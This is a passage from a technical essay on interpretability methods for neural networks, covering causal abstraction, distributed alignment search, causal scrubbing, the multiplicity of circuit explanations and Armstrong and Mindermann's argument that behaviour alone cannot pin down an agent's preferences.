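|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who knows B₁ and B₂ can work out D₁ and D₂, and vice versa. In that sense, the circuit has two equally complete divisions, one into the first pair's result and the verdict, and the other into the two pairs' results.

The divisions disagree about what counts as changing one thing. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), so both pairs match.

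| Intervention | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Set D₁ to 0 and leave D₂ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

If we set D₁ to 0, the answer stays the same, because nothing in the circuit reads D₁. Someone who thinks in terms of B₁ and B₂ would say we changed both and the changes cancelled out. To change B₁ alone, we have to set D₁ to 0 and give D₂ a new rule that makes it 1 when the second pair differs. This is a much bigger operation than setting one variable, but it has exactly the effect the pair-by-pair model predicts.

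Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit really computes the pair-by-pair method, because the translation gives us complete control over it in terms of B₁ and B₂. Many people will feel that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues think this feeling comes from our sense of what makes a good explanation, and they grant that a true claim about what a system computes may explain very little.

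The circuit also shows why a correlation is not enough to justify a label. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be capable of being wrong. D₁ carries perfect information about the first pair, so a researcher who only recorded its values would label it "first pair matches". But D₁ fails the second condition, because the circuit never uses it.

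### Distributed alignment search

The first researchers to test neural networks this way had to choose which groups of neurons to try. If they chose the wrong ones, they could miss structure that was there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the modules by training and doesn't require them to be sets of neurons.

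They explain the idea with a tiny network that computes AND, so it should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its two neurons are

n₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

n₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.8. These neurons hold the two inputs turned through 20°. Suppose we think that neuron 1 carries the first input. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy neuron 1. If we are right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1.

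| | n₁ | n₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with neuron 1 copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying the neuron fails. But if we turn the activations back through 20°, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. We can copy that coordinate, turn the result forward again and let the network continue, and it gives the right answer. Here we could read the angle off the weights. In a larger network, DAS has to learn it:

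1. Choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to set aside for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source input, and work out what the high-level model would answer on the base if one of its variables took its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
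5. Adjust R so that the network's answer moves closer to the high-level model's answer.
6. Repeat for many combinations of inputs, and then measure the IIA.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

h_new = R⁻¹(P_keep R h_base + P_swap R h_source),

where P_swap selects the chosen coordinates and P_keep selects the rest. Training changes only R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay as they were.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS on networks that had learned the pair-matching task from examples. Each object was a vector of random numbers, and the networks were perfectly accurate even on objects absent from training. The researchers tested three high-level models that all solve the task. The first has a variable for each pair, as in the pair-by-pair model. The second checks only the first pair as an intermediate step and does everything else at the end. The third only stores the first object until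 the end. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Best group found by searching neurons | Neuron grouping closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

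The network therefore contains a module for each pair, but apparently only with a rotation. The neuron search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, so it missed a grouping that scored 0.73, though even that score is far from perfect.

The high scores for two different high-level models don't conflict, because the model that checks only the first pair is the pair-by-pair model with one variable left out. The pair-by-pair model's best score fell from 0.67 in the second layer to 0.53 in the third. The network may have combined the two results into a verdict by the third layer, so a researcher who examined only that last layer would conclude that the network never checks the pairs separately.

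DAS may have created these modules rather than found them. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three training runs and measured IIA on the same examples used to train the rotation, and both choices favour high scores. But DAS had just as much freedom when used to look for the identity of the first object, and it did no better than chance.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the IIA at all, so the result for the small trained networks is convincing. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, the IIA did rise, because a large random layer gives the search more to choose from. A high IIA for a layer with thousands of neurons is therefore weaker evidence unless the researchers also report the IIA that DAS reaches on an untrained network of the same size.

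### A module that passes under the wrong label

The same paper applied DAS to BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the entailment. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

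In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, DAS found modules for both variables with an IIA of 1.00. The closest grouping of neurons scored 0.51. (The paper also gives nine scores for a search over neurons, but they are identical to the nine for pair matching, which looks like a copying error.)

Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation on the entailment module. It split the module almost perfectly into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the module seems to hold "taxi" and "car", and later layers can compute from these that one entails the other. A researcher who stopped at the first result would have labelled the module "entailment". That label correctly predicts the result of every swap, since replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, but it is wrong about what the module stores.

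In the same test on the module for the first pair in the pair-matching network, the identity of the first object scored only 0.50 to 0.51. That module does hold the result of the comparison and not the objects compared. Someone who claims to have found a module for a belief or a goal could run the same test to see whether it holds the belief or goal itself, or only the evidence that later layers use to compute it.

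### What a search can miss

DAS starts with an algorithm and then looks for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". DAS can't find an algorithm that nobody has thought of, and a perfect score doesn't rule out other divisions that would score just as well.

IIA also compares only the final answers. If a network always answers yes, every high-level model that always answers yes will have an IIA of 100%, even if its middle variables correspond to nothing in the network. Full causal abstraction is stricter because it also requires the middle states to correspond.

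Rotations can miss structure too. In their 2025 paper on explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that memorise a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates, although a non-linear translation could. The paper mentions no confirmed comparable case in a large language model. *Addressing divergent representations* describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with a more general invertible function and reserves some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

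Other researchers have made DAS easier to use on large models. The original method needs a separate search for the number of coordinates to give each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number during training and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model. Researchers still use DAS in much the same form. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to locate the variables of an addition algorithm in Llama, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how language models track the right pronoun for a person. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally derives the rotated swaps, which the original work did not do.

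### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a different test, which intervenes only on the network. A researcher proposes a high-level model and matches its variables to parts of the network. An algorithm then replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the behaviour shouldn't change if the proposal is right. If a part is supposed to carry a variable, the replacement must come from an input that gives that variable the same value, but if the proposal treats a connection as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. Redwood Research tried the method on a small language model that continues repeated sequences and on a model that checks whether brackets balance.

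On the pair-matching network, the grouping of units 1 and 2 passes causal scrubbing. If the first pair is (0, 1), we can replace these units' values with those for (1, 0), which also doesn't match, without changing the answer. The claim that units 1 and 3 carry "first pair matches" fails. If it were true, we could run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) with the values of units 1 and 3 from (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair also matches, and get the same answer. But this switches unit 3 on and changes the answer from yes to no.

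An interchange intervention can change a variable's value and check that the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing keeps the value and checks that the answer stays the same, so it can fail to reveal that a part does nothing. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the verdict in the circuit with D₁ and D₂ depends on both variables. Replacing D₁ with its value from another input whose first pair also matches has no effect, as the claim predicts. To expose the mistake with causal scrubbing, a researcher would have to test a second proposal in which D₁ is irrelevant and find that it does equally well.

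## Why many divisions pass the same test

Philosophers worried that too many computational descriptions fit the same physical system long before anyone intervened on a neural network. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock implements every finite automaton. In simplified form, suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's exact physical state is slightly different at every moment, so its states at four successive moments, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all distinct. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that a wall implements a word-processing program.

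We can't tell from this grouping what the rock would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers replied that the parts have to match too. As Geiger and colleagues describe his account, a computation's state has several components, like the two comparisons in the pair-by-pair model. An object implements the computation only if it divides into corresponding parts that affect one another as the computation's rules require.

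Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise and rules out the rock. But many conflicting divisions of a neural network satisfy it.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search, carried out in two ways, for explanations of a small network trained to compute XOR. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

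In the first search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, working forward from the inputs. Many neurons allow more than one reading because, like Shagrir's gate, they compute different functions at different thresholds. Each neuron's reading has to fit those of earlier neurons, which rules out some combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543.

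In the second search, they started from algorithms. Their method can list 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a network of this depth. They tried two of these formulas by hand, looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

The first set of numbers probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted two circuits as different even if they differed by a single connection, though they ignored trivial differences such as swapping the names of 0 and 1. The placements are harder to dismiss, because they survived interventions and the two algorithms take different steps.

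The researchers then repeated both searches on many networks of different sizes.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers had time to test only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

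The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations dropped significantly from one gate to four and showed no clear change after that. A network that uses most of its capacity presumably has fewer unused parts that could support a rival explanation. Language models perform an enormous number of tasks with the same weights, so they may have fewer explanations per task than their size alone would suggest.

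In one experiment on real data, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its first two hidden layers had 128 neurons each, too many to search exhaustively, but the later layers had only three each. The researchers searched these later layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no perfect circuits or at least 3,209. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so this is only weak evidence about larger networks.

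### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Those searches considered only modules made of whole neurons, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations before we swap parts of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any alignment map at all. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

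1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

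Most of these assumptions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfies the second when its weights are random and its activations are treated as exact real numbers. The third can fail in principle for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs the map. In a simple case, the layer has two neurons and the algorithm has one intermediate variable. We number the inputs. Since every input has its own activation vector, we can choose a map that replaces each vector with its input's number, written twice. The vector for input 17 becomes (17, 17), and the vector for input 42 becomes (42, 42). We then treat the first coordinate as the module for the variable.

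If we copy the module from input 42 into a run on input 17, we get (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces. From these two numbers we can work out what the algorithm would answer on input 17 if its variable had the value from input 42. We haven't yet decided which activations (42, 17) should turn back into, so if the answer is "yes", we pick activations that no input uses and that make the network output "yes". We then do the same for every other pair of inputs.

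Every swap now has the predicted effect, whichever algorithm we started with. But the network only converted the final activations into an answer, and we built all the steps of the algorithm into our choice of map. Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. Chalmers's requirement doesn't block it, since each variable has its own coordinate and responds correctly to interventions.

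The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as non-linear maps. They started with a small network that had learned the pair-matching task. When they used rotations, the IIA for the two comparisons dropped in the third layer, as it had in the original work on DAS, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. So the evidence that this kind of network has merged the two comparisons by the third layer depends on using rotations. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

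The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the indirect-object task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With non-linear maps, this algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%, although untrained models can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

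The search had limits. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for pair matching that only stores the first object. When they trained the map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it couldn't score above 55%, even on its training examples. The map was apparently large enough to memorise a short list, but too small to represent the complicated function the proof describes.

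### Limiting what the map can do

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A network's next layer begins by multiplying the activations by weights, so it can extract linearly stored information in one step. If an analyst needs a much more powerful function to extract a variable, that function may be computing something that the network never computes.

The experiments give this reply some support. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA for rotations rose along with the model's accuracy, while the largest non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Some small networks store information non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps would make us miss real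 structure. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

Another response is to penalise complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Some researchers therefore reported accuracy and complexity together. Others counted the bits needed to describe the probe along with its errors, so that a probe that memorises its examples scores badly. Alignment maps could be penalised in similar ways. In the larger Pythia model, a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, whereas maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training advanced. A penalty for size could therefore help to separate the trained model from the untrained one, which the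 largest map's IIA can't do. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Even a linear map can connect neurons that the network keeps separate. Imagine a layer with two neurons. The first is −1 when a sentence is about a man and 1 when it is about a woman, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it became active, but it is 0 on every input. The network therefore makes no use of gender. Suppose we turn the axes by 45°, so that one new coordinate runs halfway between the two neurons, and copy that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. This activates the second neuron and changes the output.

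| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base (man) | −1 | 0 |
| Source (woman) | 1 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 |

The second neuron is now active and the output changes, as if the network had been using gender all along. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes the output by activating a dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such cases may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a module, and that an intervention isn't faulty just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. They also argued that the modules DAS finds still let us predict and control the network's behaviour. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both papers.

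*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats the dispute as settled once each side states its goal, which is mostly right. The rotated coordinate works for steering the network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network uses gender on ordinary sentences. In this example, they could check by holding the second neuron at 0, which leaves ordinary behaviour exactly the same but stops the swap from working.

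That check relies on one of the two directions being inactive on ordinary inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the same thing can happen when both are active. They start with a hypothetical English language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can combine the gender neuron with the verb direction, and a swap along that combination can then change "is" to "are" because the source sentence was about a woman. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the model chooses its verbs by gender.

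They call the result a parasite feature and report that DAS finds such features in practice, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. So although restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the construction in the theorem, a high IIA under a linear map still doesn't prove that the network uses the module.

### Testing on inputs of a new kind

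A map that has only memorised its examples should fail on new ones. The main experiments on the indirect-object task tested the map on new sentences that reused names from its examples. Sutter and colleagues also ran a test on the larger Pythia model with both new sentences and new names.

| Pythia model | Kind of map | IIA with familiar names | IIA with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | 100% | Low |
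| Trained | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |
| Trained | Rotation | Close to 100% | Fairly high |

The map failed on new names only when the model was untrained. Encouragingly, a fairly simple check can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, even with very flexible maps.

However, testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a bad map. In the pair-matching experiments, each object was a fresh set of random numbers, so the map that scored over 80% on an untrained network can't have memorised the objects it was tested on. More likely, the map itself had learned to compare objects. To detect this, an analyst needs to compare the result with one from an untrained network, as with DAS.

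The new inputs also have to differ in the right way. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example without an elaborate map. A system has two inputs that are always equal, and only one of them affects the output. A simple model that credits the other input passes every test on its intermediate variable. More test cases will not reveal the mistake until the two inputs differ, at which point the model makes a wrong prediction. One commenter suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but leave the explanation wrong about the cause.

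Geiger and colleagues also treat prediction as central, but they don't use it to reject the theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits, as they are with the circuit that has no variable for the second pair. They compare the result to older theorems about what any successful agent must contain, such as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

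They treat whether such a claim explains much as a separate question. A good explanation has to tell us about cases we haven't observed, because we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we often want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks are open-ended. Suppose a child succeeds at pair matching when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child really uses the pair-by-pair method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. For that to happen, two matching arrows must put the child in the same internal state that two matching faces did.

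The map in the proof gives us no such expectation, because someone has to decide by hand where to send each combination. We learn nothing about arrows from it until we have already worked out the answer. As evidence that better maps do help, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues. Huang's group used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helps to predict how the model will behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

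If every network implements every algorithm, then finding that a network implements a particular one isn't a discovery, and the interesting claim is how well the description predicts. Geiger and colleagues suggest that descriptions will predict well when they use vehicles "native to how the system works", but they don't say exactly which vehicles qualify, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between kinds of system. We still couldn't use predictive success to choose between two divisions that predict new cases equally well.

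### Evidence from trained language models

These results don't show how often someone analysing a trained language model will encounter rival divisions. The exhaustive counts come from toy networks, and Sutter and colleagues' most striking scores come from models with random weights, which analysts have no need to interpret. Their theorem covers large trained models, but it only guarantees that a suitable map exists. Several 2026 papers look for rival divisions directly in trained models.

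Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, search for circuits made of connections between a model's components. They first find a circuit that performs the task when every other connection is set to zero, then search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. In GPT-2, this produced two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Both get every example right, yet they share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that either one uses. As the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the number of connections common to all of them kept falling.

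Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. They distinguish these from backup components, which take over only when something else breaks. Their conclusion is uncertain, because when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, the search may have assembled a circuit that can do the task rather than one the intact model relies on.

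The method of removal can change the test's result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two standard methods, setting neurons to zero and giving them activations from other inputs, and finds that they disagree completely about the same neurons. The study also tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families answering ordinary questions. Alternative subsets were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This would make sense if many different small changes can alter an answer when the model is unsure.

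Other results point towards uniqueness. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) also uses the indirect-object task, but looks for the smallest set of whole attention heads that is enough for the task. It covers GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random starting point. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. With a different threshold for "enough", some of the five models also needed three.

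This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. There are 10,296 ways to choose two heads out of 144, and far more ways to choose about 1,200 connections out of 32,500. The number of rival modules we find depends on which units we use and whether we require the smallest set, so anyone claiming that a module is unique should specify both.

The problem seems to persist in somewhat larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that resulted from different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable, so the rivals are not always just different ways of writing the same thing.

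The results of tests on new inputs are also harder to interpret in trained models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task carried over to another variant. It did in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested, which covered four tasks and three models. The paper argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different variants, in which case a circuit could be right about one variant and still fail on another. A failure on new inputs therefore shows that a description doesn't generalise, but not whether it was wrong about the original inputs.

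In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid choosing between explanations by testing whether two models work in the same way without specifying what that way is. For each model, they make variants by altering components that don't matter for the task. They count the two models as equivalent if the activations of one model's variants are as similar to the other model's activations as to their own model's.

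The first trial of this method used 600 small transformers, each built to carry out one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, and pairs with different algorithms scored low. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

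If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. But to make the variants, they must already know which components don't matter for the task. That requires a circuit for each model, and the result may depend on which of several circuits they use.

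## Telling beliefs, preferences and action selection apart

Suppose an analyst settles on dividing an agent into three modules. Modules M and N receive observations and pass their results to module S, which chooses an action. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong draws an agent with this structure and labels S "action selector" and the other two "beliefs" and "preferences".

### Swapping and resizing the modules

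M and N have the same connections, so we can swap their labels and the diagram still fits. Suppose S determines whether the agent walks to the fridge by multiplying the numbers it receives, 0.5 from M and 0.8 from N. M's number could be the probability that the fridge contains cake and N's could be how good the cake would be, or the other way round. The product is 0.4 in both cases, so the agent does the same thing.

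Armstrong notes that if a label doesn't have to meet any conditions, we could even call a module "tuna". A modest condition is that the modules match the diagram, in which beliefs and preferences both take in observations and feed the action selector. This excludes arbitrary labels, but we could still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences".

The diagram also doesn't specify how big each module is. We can keep the same three boxes and arrows but move the boundaries until the "action selector" contains nearly everything that used to be in M and N, and "beliefs" and "preferences" only carry observations to it. We could instead expand "preferences" until it works out the whole answer and the selector only reads it off.

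Favouring simple descriptions makes this worse. A sensible division has to specify where beliefs end and preferences begin, which might take a very long list in a network with billions of weights. The division with conduits is shorter to describe because we only have to say that the selector is everything. Armstrong contrasts this with inferring an agent's algorithm from its behaviour, where simplicity is a good guide because it removes parts that do nothing.

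### Cake or salad

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this argument. It describes a person with two functions. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The planner therefore includes the person's reasoning, biases, mistaken beliefs and everything else about them except what they want. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if p(R) = π.

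For example, suppose an agent faces one choice, between cake and salad, and always picks cake. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

The maximiser prefers cake, while the minimiser prefers salad but reliably picks what it likes less. The third agent has no preference, and we could give it any other rewards without changing what it does. To give each agent what it prefers, we should bring the maximiser cake and the minimiser salad, and it doesn't matter what we bring the third.

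We can't tell which of the three accounts is right by watching the agent make other choices, because each account can be extended to fit whatever it does. Asking the agent doesn't settle it either, because saying "I like cake" is another action, and an agent that always minimises its reward would say it too if honesty had the higher reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem holds for every policy:

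For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because a person's planner might output the observed policy π whatever reward function we give it. This matters for a machine that tries to serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. The machine's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the largest possible.

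### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Similar theorems hold in other parts of machine learning, and researchers usually escape them by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this assumption isn't enough here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

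1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy π.
2. A short program can apply p to R, which gives π.
3. Another short program can turn π into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines the planner "do whatever π does" with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
4. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the combined length of the short programs.

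If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and c is 200 bits, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200 bits. In the diagram, the planner that ignores reward corresponds to a selector that has absorbed the functions of all the other modules, and the reward that copies the policy corresponds to a preferences module that has done the same.

A similar argument covers the planner that minimises reward. We can reverse the sign of any reward function and have the planner reverse it back, and the behaviour stays the same. This adds only a few symbols to the program. Which version needs the extra symbols depends on the programming language, since finding the smallest number in a list is no harder than finding the largest. So simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

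The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair is just "0", but they would have to know the right pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. If we count running time, the pair whose reward copies the policy looks slow, because the planner has to run the policy once for every possible action. But a planner with access to the reward's source code could detect this kind of reward and run the policy just once. If we require the planner and the reward to be equally complex, we can still use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest. Rohin Shah is more cautious in his note introducing a repost of Armstrong's argument. He describes the proof as specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive about the complexity penalties that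 machine learning researchers use in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that the sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive someone's preferences from their behaviour.

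These reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs. A degenerate pair has to include a program for the whole policy, and human behaviour is complex too. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour first computes their beliefs and preferences and then chooses an action, the degenerate pairs contain the sensible pair and can't be much simpler. So the conjecture may be false, but the four-step argument doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair are only slightly more complex.

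Another worry is that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, since we could describe the universe with a single degenerate law, "the following events happen", and a complete list of them. Few people accept that conclusion. However, a physicist who only wants to predict those events loses nothing by choosing the wrong description, because both predict them equally well, whereas someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences could lose a great deal by choosing wrongly.

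### Reading the algorithm

One of the ways around the theorem listed in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* is to look at the planner's internal structure, as an interpretability researcher would. There, this means looking inside individual people's brains. Two examples show how much looking at internal structure can help.

In the appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his confidence that she will lose. Her call fits both combinations of belief and preference.

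| | If Alice wants money | If Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| How she estimates her chance of winning | From the cards | From Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | If the chance is above 0.5 | If the chance is below 0.5 |

If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see which column it matched. But we would also have to know that the variable called "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. If it stood for her chance of losing, the rule for calling would mean the opposite.

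Armstrong also describes an agent for which even knowing what every variable means isn't enough. The agent keeps pressing button 0. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to button 1, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. That is the agent's whole algorithm, so there are no hidden variables left to interpret. We could still describe its preferences in at least three ways:

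- It wants to press button 0, and X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery.
- It wants to press button 1, and X frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation.
- It always does what it wants, and X changes what it wants.

This agent seems too simple to have preferences at all, and the question seems to make sense only for agents that plan or remember. We therefore need an account of what an agent must be like before "preference" applies to any part of it.

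### Structural assumptions

Armstrong proposes to add such an account piece by piece through structural assumptions, which are conditions a module must meet for its label to be justified. His main example is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should usually affect the beliefs module more than the preferences module. The table shows tests of this assumption, the required diagram and three similar assumptions.

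| Assumption | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The modules connect as in the diagram | Arbitrary labels such as "tuna" | Swapped labels and conduits |
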